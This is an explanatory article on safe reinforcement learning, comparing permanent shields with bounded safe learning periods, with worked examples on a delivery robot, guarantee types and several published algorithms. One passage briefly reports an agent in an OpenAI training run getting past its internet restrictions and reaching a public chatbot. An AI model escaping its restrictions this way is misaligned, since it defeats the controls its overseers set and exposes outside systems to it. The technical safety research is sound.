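# Safe learning periods in reinforcement learning: staying safe for a fixed number of steps, then extracting a final policy

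## Learning safely for a fixed time, and how it differs from a permanent shield

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program, or learner, observes the state of its environment and picks an action. It then receives a numerical reward and observes the next state. Nobody tells it which action was right. Over many steps, it tries to find the policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that collects the most reward. The Go-playing program AlphaGo learned this way, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) lists autonomous driving, manufacturing, finance and healthcare among the technique's other uses.

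Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and outside of games some errors cause damage. A safe learning period limits this risk by holding the learner to a safety guarantee for a fixed number of steps, N. Learning then stops, and the designers use the data to extract a final policy that must be both safe and close to the best available. A permanent shield, the better-known approach, is a component that stays in place and blocks or replaces unsafe actions. The two approaches can look identical for the first N steps, but after that the shield continues to correct actions, while a safe learning period relies on the final policy itself being safe.

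### States, actions and a robot on a ledge

The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The usual objective is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards in order and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Designers who knew T and the rewards could compute the best policy directly, but a learner that doesn't know them has to find out about them by acting.

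Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes on each trip. The road gives a reward of 1 and carries no risk. The ledge is a shortcut that gives a reward of 3 if the robot gets across, but the robot slips with probability q, which is not known in advance. If it slips, it slides down a slope for three steps and then falls, whatever actions it takes. This MDP has five states: the depot, three positions on the slope, and the bottom. Each trip takes one step and returns the robot to the depot unless it slips.

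A violation means reaching a state, or producing a sequence of states, that the safety requirement forbids. For the robot, the forbidden state is the bottom of the slope. Other requirements concern sequences, such as a rule that a valve must stay open for three seconds once it opens.

Whether the ledge is worth taking depends on q. At q = 0.01, a ledge trip earns an average reward of 2.97, nearly three times the road's. At q = 0.5, the average is 1.5 and the robot will soon fall. The robot can gather evidence about q only by taking the ledge, and choosing actions for the information they bring is called exploration. The experiments in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) use a common method called ε-greedy: with probability ε the learner acts at random, and otherwise it follows its current policy. With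 ε = 0.1 and two actions, the robot takes the ledge on about one trip in twenty even when its estimates favour the road. If q is 0.1, the chance of at least one slip in 100 such trips is 39%.

### Harm during learning and harm afterwards

A good final policy does not ensure safety during learning because, as Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, active data collection requires deploying partially trained policies. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) examines how to keep exploration from causing damage or injury while still learning an optimal or near-optimal policy. In their experiments, Brorholt and colleagues treat safety during training and the resulting policy as separate research questions.

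Safety during learning and the quality of the final policy should be judged separately, because either can be good while the other is bad. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages on a grid while a second drone tried to collide with it. The learner without a shield eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but it crashed many times while learning, whereas the shielded learner never crashed.

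The opposite case, in which training is safe but the learned policy is not, is easier to overlook. If a guard stops every dangerous action before it takes effect, training has no safety violations, but the learner may never find out that those actions were dangerous, and its policy can still include many of them.

A heavy penalty for falling can't protect the robot while it learns, because it has to fall to receive the penalty. Heavy penalties also don't reliably produce a safe final policy. *Safe Learning for Near Optimal Scheduling* (2020) deals with a processor that must never miss certain hard deadlines. In that setting, deep Q-learning, a standard method that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, still missed deadlines even with very high penalties and long training. This is one algorithm on one kind of problem, but it fits the 2014 work's more general point that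 a learner that maximises expected reward can accept rare, large losses if the average is good.

This separation has been on the research agenda for a while. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) devoted a chapter to safe exploration and warned that cleverer exploration could do more harm than random actions, since a learner that coherently pursues a bad plan gets further with it. The concern also applies to large AI models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on its most capable systems in September 2026 after an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

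### The basic shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a safety specification during both learning and execution. The guarantee was therefore always meant to continue after learning ended. The shield needs two inputs, neither of which involves the reward.

One ingredient is the safety specification, written in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". A specification counts as a safety specification if every sequence that breaks it does so at some definite point, after which no continuation can satisfy it. For example, "the tank never overflows" is a safety specification, but "the drone eventually arrives" is not, because at any point the drone could still arrive.

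The other ingredient is an abstraction of the environment, a coarse finite model of which observations can follow which actions. It contains no probabilities. It must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do, though it may also include things that never happen.

The construction then runs as follows.

1. The designers translate the specification into an automaton, a small machine that reads the sequence of observations and actions and enters an error state once the sequence breaks the requirement.
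2. They combine the automaton with the abstraction into a game. One player, the environment, picks each observation from those that the abstraction permits. The other player, the system, picks the actions, and it loses if the automaton ever enters its error state.
3. They solve the game by elimination. Starting from all the states without an error, they delete every state in which no action is certain to keep the play among the states that are left, and they repeat this until nothing more drops out. What survives is the safe region: the states from which some policy can avoid violations for ever. (Game theorists call it the winning region.)
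4. To each surviving state they attach the actions that lead back into the safe region whatever the environment does. That list of allowed actions is the shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows out at up to 1 litre a second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states, and its shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. In the worst case, with no outflow, three seconds at 2 litres a second adds 6 litres, which takes the level from 93 to 99 litres but makes the tank overflow if it starts at 94. The shield therefore blocks the action at 94 litres, while the level is still safe, because the tank could overflow before the valve is allowed to close.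 The same paper gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before it reaches the edge.

This kind of shield is as permissive as strict safety allows. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it blocks an action only if some environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, would give a non-zero chance of a violation no matter how the learner behaved afterward. The shield therefore treats a one-in-a-million risk the same as a certain disaster. Because the robot could slip on the ledge, the strict shield blocks the ledge, and the robot takes the road forever, collecting 1 per trip and learning nothing about q. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) loosens the rule by blocking an action only when its probability of a violation exceeds that of the safest action by more than a chosen threshold. A designer can go further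 and give the learner a risk budget, which is the probability of a violation it is still allowed from the current step on.

A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the learner has chosen and, if it isn't allowed, substitutes one that is. For the robot, a preemptive shield would list only "road", while a post-posed shield would replace a choice of "ledge" with "road". Koenighofer and colleagues note that post-posed shields are generally easier to attach because they work with learning algorithms that cannot accept a list of forbidden actions.

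Substitution raises the question, though, of what reward the robot should record for "ledge" when it proposed the ledge but drove the road. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The first is to record an artificial punishment. The robot may well then learn to stop proposing the ledge, but nothing guarantees that every unsafe action disappears from the final policy. The second is to record the reward that the substitute action earned. "Ledge" and "road" then both score exactly 1, so the robot has no reason to prefer either, and its final policy may well be to take the ledge. That is harmless while the shield is in place, but without it the robot would drive onto the ledge on its next trip. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that under either option, the shield has to stay on after learning.

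Preemptive shielding avoids the muddled rewards, but the learned policy may still be unsafe without the shield. A learner that keeps a table of estimated values never updates the entry for an action it was never offered. If the table started with optimistic values, a common way to encourage exploration, the untouched entry for "ledge" may be the highest when the list of allowed actions is removed.

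In the 2017 paper's experiments, the guarantee held on small simulated problems. A car learning to drive around a block was still crashing at the end of the simulation without a shield, but with one it never crashed and learned faster. On a grid with walls and bombs, only the unshielded learners collected negative rewards. These results depend on a correct abstraction of the environment, and for the grids it was exact. If the real environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the guarantee no longer holds. This is by design, because the game counts every such play as a win for the system. Alechina and Logan call this a debatable choice in their lecture slides, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*. No shield can guarantee safety against events that its model excludes, but the people who run the system should know about this limit.

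### A permanent shield and a bounded period, step by step

With a permanent shield, events run like this:

1. The designers build the shield from the specification and a model of the environment.
2. At each step the shield filters the learner's action, the environment responds, and the learner updates its policy.
3. At some point learning slows down or stops. The shield carries on, and step ten million gets the same treatment as step one.

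The guarantee here applies to the learner's policy and the shield together, not to the policy alone. Brorholt and colleagues define a shielded policy as one that follows the learner's policy wherever the shield allows the learner's action, and otherwise takes some action that the shield does allow. The guarantee in the 2018 paper on probabilistic shields has much the same condition, since it holds during exploration "or as long as the shield is used".

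A bounded learning period goes differently:

1. The designers fix N and state the safety requirement, along with whatever they know about the environment.
2. For steps 1 to N they restrict the learner to a set of allowed actions. A shield can do this job. The learner spends these steps collecting evidence about transition probabilities and rewards.
3. After step N learning stops, and the designers compute a final policy from the evidence.
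4. They remove the restriction. The final policy runs alone, and any unsafe action in it will take effect.

Brorholt and colleagues consider collecting data with ordinary reinforcement learning and then computing a shield from it, but they reject this for real systems because nothing protects the data collection. A bounded safe learning period protects the collection and must also produce a final policy at the end. The 2020 scheduling work roughly follows this pattern. The designers know the deadlines and which durations are possible, but not how likely each duration is. They learn a model of the tasks and use it to compute schedules that meet every hard deadline and come close to the lowest penalty for missing soft ones.

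A permanent shield has the advantage that the learner can remain a black box. Given a finite MDP whose safety-relevant dynamics are known, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers formal safety guarantees both throughout learning and at test time, with no loss of reward compared with the best safe policy. But the shield, its model and its sensors must all work at every step for the life of the system. Some shields decide which actions are safe while the system runs, and *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) acknowledges that its method offers no worst-case bound on computation time. Shields computed in advance can be very large, because, as Alechina and Logan point out, their size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. A final policy, by contrast, is fixed, so an engineer can analyse it once before release and then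 run it on cheap hardware. Whether learned policies are fit to run without a shield is an empirical question, and the case study in the online-shielding paper suggests that its shields were still needed after training.

| | Permanent shield | Bounded learning period |
|---|---|---|
| Needs before step 1 | A safety specification and a conservative model of the environment | A safety specification, enough prior knowledge to keep N steps safe, and a value for N |
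| Needs after step N | A working shield, with its model and sensors, at every step | Enough data from the N steps to compute a policy that is safe alone |
| Who enforces safety after step N | The shield | Nobody: the final policy must be safe by itself |
| What can fail | The model omits something that really happens; the shield breaks down or answers too late | The model omits something that really happens; N is too small; the extracted policy is unsafe; the learner is already doomed at step N |

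The last entry in the table is peculiar to the bounded arrangement, and it is easy to write a guarantee that misses it.

### The trap at the end of the period

Suppose the designers promise that the robot will commit no violation in its first N = 100 steps. If the robot slips onto the slope in step t, it slides for the next three steps and reaches the bottom at the end of step t + 3. A slip in step 97 therefore breaks the promise, because the robot hits the bottom in step 100. If it slips one step later, it hits the bottom in step 101, which the promise doesn't cover.

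So a robot can take the road for 97 trips and the ledge for the last three, and still be certain to stay safe for all N = 100 steps. A learner that seeks reward has a strong incentive to do this, because with q = 0.1 the three ledge trips give an average total reward of about 7.3, against 3 for the road. They also provide the only evidence about q in the whole period. But with probability 1 − (1 − q)³, which is 27% at this q, the designers take over a robot that is already sliding down the slope and can no longer avoid a violation, even though its log shows 100 steps without one.

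No improvement in the final policy can help once the robot is on the slope, because nothing it does there can change the outcome. Researchers who started from quite different problems call such states dead-ends. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), a study of hospital patients, defines a dead-end as a state from which a bad outcome follows with probability one regardless of later treatment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) applies this to control, where even the optimal safe policy is safe only outside the dead-ends.

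Alechina and Logan's slides contain what may be the smallest example. A game has states 0, 1 and 2, and only state 2 is forbidden. In state 0 the system can choose "stay" and remain there forever. In state 1 the environment can move the game to state 2 whatever the system does. State 1 is not itself a violation, but the elimination procedure deletes it in the first round, leaving {0} as the safe region. State 1 is slightly better than the robot's slope because the environment might not move to state 2, but a safety guarantee cannot depend on that.

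A strict permanent shield avoids this problem because it keeps the system in the safe region at every step and has no last step. Many probabilistic shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead, and for them that number matters. From the depot, a ledge trip that goes wrong takes four steps to reach the bottom, one for the slip and three for sliding. A shield that always looks four steps ahead accounts for that fall, but one that looks three steps ahead always treats the ledge as completely safe. In a bounded period that counts violations only up to N, the look-ahead shrinks as the end approaches, so the ledge starts to look safe when three steps are left.

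One repair is to keep checking for violations for a fixed number of steps after step N. That works if the designers know the longest slide in the environment, but a five-step check could miss a fall at the end of a ten-step slope. It is better to require no violation in steps 1 to N and a state at step N that lies in the safe region. The designers then don't need to know the longest slide, because the definition of the safe region already covers the whole future. Where the learner may take some risk, they require both conditions to hold together with high probability. For the robot, the condition on the final state is enough, because the robot cannot return from the bottom of the slope, so if it stands in the depot after step 100, it cannot have fallen earlier. In a system that can crash and drive on, both conditions are necessary.

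The trap matters little in a simulator if training can restart from the initial state, as Brorholt and colleagues assume, because a restart would rescue a sliding robot. A physical robot starts work wherever the learning period leaves it, so the period must end inside the safe region. Even then, the guarantee is only that some policy can keep the robot safe from that point on. A robot waiting in the depot at step N meets this condition, but if its final policy is "always take the ledge", it will eventually fall for any q above zero. The final policy must therefore also keep the robot in the safe region.

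## Stating the guarantee and what must be known before learning starts

A promise that a robot "will be safe while it learns" is too vague to check. A checkable guarantee must include the maximum probability of a violation, the number of steps over which that limit applies, and whether it also covers the final policy. Published guarantees differ on all three, so two that sound alike can permit very different amounts of harm.

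### Sure, almost-sure and probabilistic safety

Sure safety means that no sequence of events allowed by the model contains a violation, while almost-sure safety means that a violation has probability zero. The two can differ, as when someone tosses a coin forever: it will land heads at some point with probability one, although an endless row of tails is possible. For safety requirements in a finite MDP, they are equivalent if the model lists exactly the transitions that can happen, because any violation takes a finite number of steps and a finite sequence of possible steps always has a probability above zero. In practice, they differ when the model also allows events that never happen. A strict shield built on such a cautious abstraction guards against those events too, which almost-sure safety doesn't require.

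Probabilistic safety limits the probability of a violation to at most p, while a limit on expected cost restricts only an average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an expected-cost limit. Its learner works in episodes, which are runs of fixed length, and in every episode its policy must keep the expected total cost under the true dynamics at or below a number d. If an episode can contain at most one fall and a fall costs 1, then d = 0.1 limits the probability of a fall to 10% per episode. But if damage can accumulate within an episode, the limit doesn't restrict how the damage is spread across episodes. For example, d = 1 allows one unit of damage in every episode, but it also allows 100 units in one episode out of 100.

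Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, rule out the second case by requiring that, with probability one, no run accumulates more than M units of damage. They also note that the two kinds of limit are equivalent when the limit is zero, because a cost that is never negative averages zero only if it is zero with probability one.

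When the designers have to estimate the transition probabilities, the guarantee also depends on the chance that the learned model is wrong. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) includes both probabilities in its guarantee. With a stated confidence, the learned model contains the true MDP, and if it does, the chance of a violation is at most p. If the model has a 5% chance of being wrong and p is also 5%, the total chance of a violation in one run can reach 5% + 95% × 5%, or 9.75%. Over many runs, the risk that the model is wrong is taken only once, while the risk of a violation under a correct model recurs in every run.

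In a theorem, "with high probability" often accounts only for the chance that the learner's model is wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) requires the cost of every action to stay at or below a threshold with high probability. Each action has a fixed cost that the learner measures with noise, so the probability refers to whether the learner's estimates are right.

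### Per step, per run or over the whole period

If the designers allow a 10% chance of a violation per run, and the learning period consists of 100 independent runs, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 99.997%. To keep that chance at or below 5%, they must limit the chance of a violation in each run to 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.05%.

Runs in a learning period are rarely independent, since each policy depends on what happened earlier. Dividing 5% by 100 gives almost the same figure and doesn't require independence, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The table shows what different limits permit if the steps or runs are independent and each uses its full allowance.

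| Limit | Chance of a violation in one run of 100 steps | Chance of a violation in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% per step | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 10% per run | 10% | 99.997% |
| 0.05% per run | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| 5% for the whole period | at most 5% | at most 5% |

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, warn against confusing safety at each step with safety of the whole trajectory. They argue that under a per-step limit, a violation becomes certain as the number of steps grows. This is strictly true only if the learner keeps taking the risk it is allowed, but the limit permits that.

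The probabilistic shield that Brorholt and colleagues use allows an action if some continuation keeps the chance of a violation over the next h steps at or below a threshold θ. It ignores risk that the learner has already taken, which keeps the computation manageable but lets the total risk grow. If θ is 10% and a trip along the slippery ledge has a 5% chance of ending in a fall, the shield allows the ledge every time, and the chance of a fall over 100 trips is 99.4%. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead carries a risk budget from step to step. A budget of 10% allows two ledge trips, which have a combined 9.75% chance of a fall, but not a third.

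Some guarantees apply to each policy update rather than to each step or run. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) proves that, if there is enough data and the current policy is safe according to the estimates, the next policy meets a given constraint with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With δ = 0.1%, the chance that one update fails is at most 0.2%. Over 100 updates, the union bound guarantees only that the chance of any failure is at most 20%.

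### One statement for the learning period, another for the final policy

Few papers state guarantees for both safety during a fixed number of learning steps and the quality of the final policy. The clearest statement is in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022). The learner interacts with the environment for N rounds of H steps each and then returns a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, every action in these rounds must be safe, the returned policy must take only safe actions, and its expected reward must be within ε of the best available.

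A general version for a learning period of N steps could read:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ₁, no violation occurs in steps 1 to N, and the state at step N lies in the safe region.
2. With probability at least 1 − δ₂, the final policy has at most probability p of a violation during its first K steps of use, and its expected reward is within ε of that of the safe-optimal policy, the best policy among those that meet the safety requirement.

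The numbers in the two statements need not match, because engineers may be standing by during the learning period, whereas the final policy may run unwatched for years. The statement about the final policy must include the service life K because small risks accumulate. A limit of 0.05% per run kept the chance of a violation during the learning period within 5%, but at 20 runs a day the same limit permits a 97% chance of a violation within a year. If the final policy is to run indefinitely, only p = 0 or a limit on the rate of violations makes sense.

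Other work guarantees safety for all time. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their learner is in a safe state at every step. It explores until its uncertainty about safety falls below a chosen bound, then pursues reward inside the area it has certified. Vignola and colleagues guarantee that the cost limit holds in every run, that learning ends after a finite number of runs, and that the resulting policy is near-optimal. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) adds an explicit upper bound on exploration time for the worst case, in which the algorithm must learn the dynamics everywhere. A guarantee for all time covers the first N steps for any N, so designers can stop at any point, but they still need a separate argument that N steps provide enough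 data for the second statement.

### Why a learner that knows nothing cannot promise zero violations

Suppose a learner has two levers. In one possible world the left lever causes a violation, in another the right one does, and nothing the learner can observe beforehand distinguishes the two worlds. Tossing a coin gives it a 50% chance of a violation in each. No algorithm can do better in both worlds, because the probabilities of pulling left and right add up to one, so at least one of them is 50% or more. Refusing to pull either lever doesn't help, because waiting is also an action and someone must already know that it is safe.

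Vignola and colleagues call safety without prior knowledge an ill-posed problem in general. Castellano and colleagues, whose learner starts without a model, accept that violations during training are unavoidable.

A learner may know enough to avoid the first violation but too little to learn anything, as with the delivery robot that a strict shield confines to the road. To learn more, the learner needs information that connects the actions it has tried with those it hasn't.

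### What different kinds of prior knowledge buy

If the full safety dynamics are known, meaning which states are dangerous and how likely each action is to lead to them, a shield can enforce the chosen limit from the first step and the learner only has to learn the rewards. Some methods need only half of this knowledge. The algorithm of Murali and colleagues, motivated by a Mars rover, requires knowing where each action leads but not which places are safe. Roderick and colleagues' method requires knowing which actions do immediate harm but not where actions lead. Either kind of knowledge can be wrong, for instance when a worn wheel makes the rover drift. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points to methods that learn an approximate safety model while the policy trains, and adds that combining them with its shields gives provable safety only where formal guarantees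 on the model's accuracy exist.

A transition graph, which records possible next states without their probabilities, is easier to obtain than the full model. If the designers also know which states are forbidden, the graph works as well as the full model for guaranteeing zero violations, because the elimination procedure behind a strict shield doesn't use probabilities. The graph alone can't support a 5% limit, since a ledge with a 1% chance of a slip has the same graph as one with a 50% chance.

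Brorholt and colleagues therefore add estimates. One of their estimators puts an interval around each unknown probability and divides δ among the transitions, so that all the intervals are correct at once with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 5% and 1,000 transitions, each interval may be wrong with probability at most 0.005%, so narrowing it takes a lot of data. Errors in the graph matter as they do in a strict shield's abstraction, where an extra transition only makes the learner too cautious but a missing one voids the guarantee.

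A baseline policy gives the learner something safe to fall back on. Amani and colleagues assume that every state has one safe action with a known cost strictly below the threshold, and suggest that this action could come from a company's current practice. If the cost is unknown, the learner first measures it by repeating the safe action between 16 ln K / g² and 64 ln K / g² times, where K is the number of runs and g is the gap between the action's cost and the threshold. For 100,000 runs and a gap of 0.1, this is roughly 18,000 to 74,000 repetitions, and halving the gap quadruples both numbers.

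A good track record is only limited evidence that a baseline is safe. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the baseline's failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, and supporting a limit of 0.05% takes about 6,000 such runs. The record also covers only the states that the baseline normally visits. A learner may leave those states and then return control to the baseline in a state where it has never been tested.

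Earlier data or a simulator can replace a model if the designers track the uncertainty. Twenty ledge trips without a slip give a point estimate of zero for the chance of slipping, but at 95% confidence the true chance could be as high as 13.9%. In experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, a shield that relied on point estimates could violate the safety requirement, so they build theirs from sets of plausible probabilities. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach with a fixed dataset. It computes the best chance of reaching the goal while avoiding danger under the worst model in the learned intervals, and proves that, with a stated confidence, the true chance is at least as high.

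Such proofs assume that the data come from the system the learner will run on. Vignola and colleagues allow for a mismatch between a simulator and reality, but someone has to supply a bound on that mismatch, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real mismatch is larger.

A learner can use similarity between states to infer whether places it hasn't visited are safe. Murali and colleagues assume a known limit on how fast safety can change with distance. If safety drops by at most 1 unit per metre and a place has a margin of 3 units, everywhere within 3 metres of it is safe. If safety actually drops by 2 units per metre, only places within 1.5 metres are safe.

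### Practising on a similar case

Roderick and colleagues develop the idea of similarity for environments where actions have random outcomes. Their example is a tightrope walker who must cross between two towers and practises on a rope a few feet off the ground. The designers give the learner a function α that matches each outcome on one rope with an outcome on the other, and a distance Δ such that

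Σ |T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s′))| ≤ Δ,

where T gives the transition probabilities, (s, a) is a state and action on the practice rope, (s̃, ã) is its counterpart on the real one, and the sum runs over all next states s′. If the ropes behave identically, Δ is 0.

To guarantee safety, the learner must know every possible outcome of an action, but no number of trials can prove that a rare outcome is impossible. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume a known constant τ such that every transition has probability either zero or at least τ. With τ = 0.05, the chance that 270 trials all miss a given possible outcome is below one in a million. They also assume that each state and action on the way back to safety has a counterpart in the known safe set at a distance of at most τ/4. Since every probability is either zero or at least τ, a difference of τ/4 can't make an outcome possible for one and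 impossible for the other. The learner can therefore discover everything that could happen on the way back by practising on the counterparts in the safe set.

The algorithm starts from a set of state-action pairs that the designers know to be safe, and adds a new pair only once it has established a safe route back. This keeps it off any slope from which no action can save it. What it achieves has the name Safe-PAC-MDP, after "probably approximately correct", the standard term for a result that is within a stated error with at least a stated probability. With probability at least 1 − δ:

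- the learner never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs;
- the number of steps on which its expected future reward falls more than ε below that of the safe-optimal policy is at most a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1 − γ), 1/τ and the time it takes to travel between safe states.

The first condition is more than enough for a bounded learning period. The second is less useful than it looks, because it limits how many poor steps there are but not when they occur, so some may still come after step N. Ignoring constants, the formula also requires more than a billion samples of each state-action pair for ε = 0.1, a discount factor γ of 0.95 and 100 states. Roderick and colleagues say they did not aim for a tight bound, and their experiments used more realistic settings.

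The algorithm reached no unsafe states in tests on a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous cells and on a platform game in which a bad jump makes a fall unavoidable. Three standard learners, which also had the analogies but no safety restriction, averaged 85, 915 and 5,016 unsafe states on the grid. The algorithm's safety depends on correct analogies, though. If wind sways the high rope but not the low one, practising on the low rope gives the agent wrong information about the high one.

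### Learning from yes-or-no answers

Sometimes a person can recognise an unsafe action but can't say numerically how unsafe it is. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that must not roll down the stairs or over electrical cords. Between runs, their algorithm SABRE submits pairs of a state and an action to the owner, who labels each one safe or unsafe. The robot must have already observed the state, but it doesn't have to try the action, so it can learn that driving forward at the top of the stairs is unsafe without doing it.

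Labels alone cover only the cases that the owner has seen. To generalise, the designers supply a class of candidate rules, such as "safe if the robot is more than c centimetres from an edge" for every possible c. They also supply a baseline policy, which for a vacuum cleaner may be to stand still. SABRE then proceeds as follows:

1. It discards every candidate rule that contradicts a label.
2. It restricts itself to policies that all the remaining rules classify as safe, plus the baseline.
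3. Among these it trains a policy to reach states where the remaining rules disagree about some action.
4. It runs that policy, sends the disputed cases to the owner, and repeats.
5. At the end it ignores disagreement and finds the policy with the highest reward among those it now knows to be safe.

If the true rule is among the candidates, SABRE is certain to take no unsafe actions during training and to return a safe policy, which therefore needs no shield afterwards. The guarantee that the policy is near-optimal is only probabilistic.

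The method also requires little labeling from the owner. The bound on the number of labels grows with log(1/ε), while the bound on the number of runs grows at least as fast as 1/ε. Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore triples the bound on labels and multiplies the bound on runs by at least 100. In a small simulated test of 7,000 runs, repeated five times, SABRE requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it met and took no unsafe actions. It ended with roughly the same reward as a standard algorithm that took many unsafe actions.

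Bennett and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, which is that the safety guarantee fails if the true rule isn't among the candidates. For example, if a wet floor makes the robot slide, no rule based on distance alone is correct. The labels also have to take delayed harm into account. An owner who objects only to the final movement over the edge may approve an earlier movement after which the robot can no longer stop.

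### Accepting a limited number of violations

Castellano and colleagues do not require a safe starting set. Their learner discovers danger by causing damage. It first treats every state-action pair as safe, then samples pairs and permanently removes any pair that causes damage or leads to a state whose actions have all been removed. This never removes a safe pair, because a safe pair cannot cause damage and always leads to a state with another safe pair.

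In the simplest case the actions are slot machines with no states. A machine that fails 5% of the time takes 20 pulls on average to unmask, and it fails once. For an MDP, the expected number of samples until every unsafe pair is gone is at most

(L + 1) · (|S||A| / ρ) · log(|S||A| + 1),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ρ is a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, and L is the longest delay between an unsafe action and the damage it may cause. With 100 states, 4 actions, ρ = 0.05 and a delay of three steps, this comes to about 192,000 samples. To be 95% sure of having found every unsafe pair, the learner needs about 766,000.

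Castellano and colleagues call every use of an unsafe pair an exposure, whether or not it causes damage, and the same formula bounds the expected number of exposures. Damage is far rarer. The first damaging event removes the pair responsible, so there can be at most 400 such events in the example, one per pair. That may be tolerable for a cheap robot that bumps into walls, but not for one that falls off a ledge.

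The proof also assumes the learner can sample any state-action pair at any time, which is possible in a simulator but usually not on a physical robot. In the paper's main experiment, a simulated robot drove around a square with an obstacle for two million runs to find the unsafe pairs. A new learner that avoided those pairs then reached its goal in all 100 test runs, while an ordinary learner reached it in 49 after 50,000 training runs. This comparison doesn't count the two million runs used to find the unsafe pairs.

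Even here, the designers need prior knowledge to choose N. A long stretch without damage doesn't prove that no unsafe pairs remain, and the designers can calculate a stopping time from the formula only if they already know ρ and L. If they had the transition graph and knew which transitions cause damage, they could compute the same list of unsafe pairs before the first step, without causing any damage.

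## Working out which actions are allowed during learning

If the designers tolerate no risk, a short loop can find every unsafe action from the transition graph and the forbidden states, and its result is unique. If they tolerate even a small probability of a violation, some actions are safe only in combination with certain others. The designers then need either a solver that picks one safe combination or a learner that tracks the risk it takes.

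### The safe region

The loop is the elimination that builds a strict shield, with chance in place of the opposing player. It works backward from the forbidden states:

1. Mark every forbidden state.
2. Delete every action that could lead to a marked state.
3. Mark every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a pass marks no new state.

The unmarked states are the safe region.

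For the delivery robot, the designers start by marking the bottom of the slope. Every action at the lowest position on the slope leads to the bottom, so the first pass deletes those actions and marks that position. The next two passes mark the middle and top positions. The fourth pass deletes "ledge" at the depot, because a slip would put the robot at the top of the slope. "Road" is still allowed, so the depot stays unmarked and the loop ends. Every pass except the last marks a new state, so the number of passes never exceeds the number of states.

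The remaining actions form a permissive policy, which gives each state a set of allowed actions and lets the learner choose among them. Each deleted action has some chance of leading to a marked state, from which no policy can rule out a violation. Since allowed actions lead only to unmarked states, where at least one action is again allowed, the learner can choose any allowed action at each step without leaving the safe region. Whether an action is allowed never depends on which other allowed actions the learner uses, so there is a single largest permissive policy.

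The loop uses no probabilities, so a more precise estimate of the robot's chance of slipping doesn't put "ledge" on the list. To add it, the designers would have to show that the chance is exactly zero.

### Actions that are safe only separately

When the limit on the probability of reaching a bad state is above zero, the list of allowed actions is no longer unique. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a small example. The paper is about robots that know how likely each action is to lead to each state, but not what each action costs. In the example, a learner chooses between actions a and b in state s₀, and between c and d in state s₁. The probability of reaching the bad state, s₂, must not exceed 0.3.

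The following probabilities fit the example. Action a leads to s₁ with probability 0.6, and action b leads there with probability 0.4. From s₁, action c leads to s₂ with probability 0.6, and action d leads there with probability 0.4. Otherwise, the run ends harmlessly.

| Choice in s₀ | Choice in s₁ | Probability of reaching s₂ | Within the limit of 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | 0.36 | No |
| a | d | 0.24 | Yes |
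| b | c | 0.24 | Yes |
| b | d | 0.16 | Yes |

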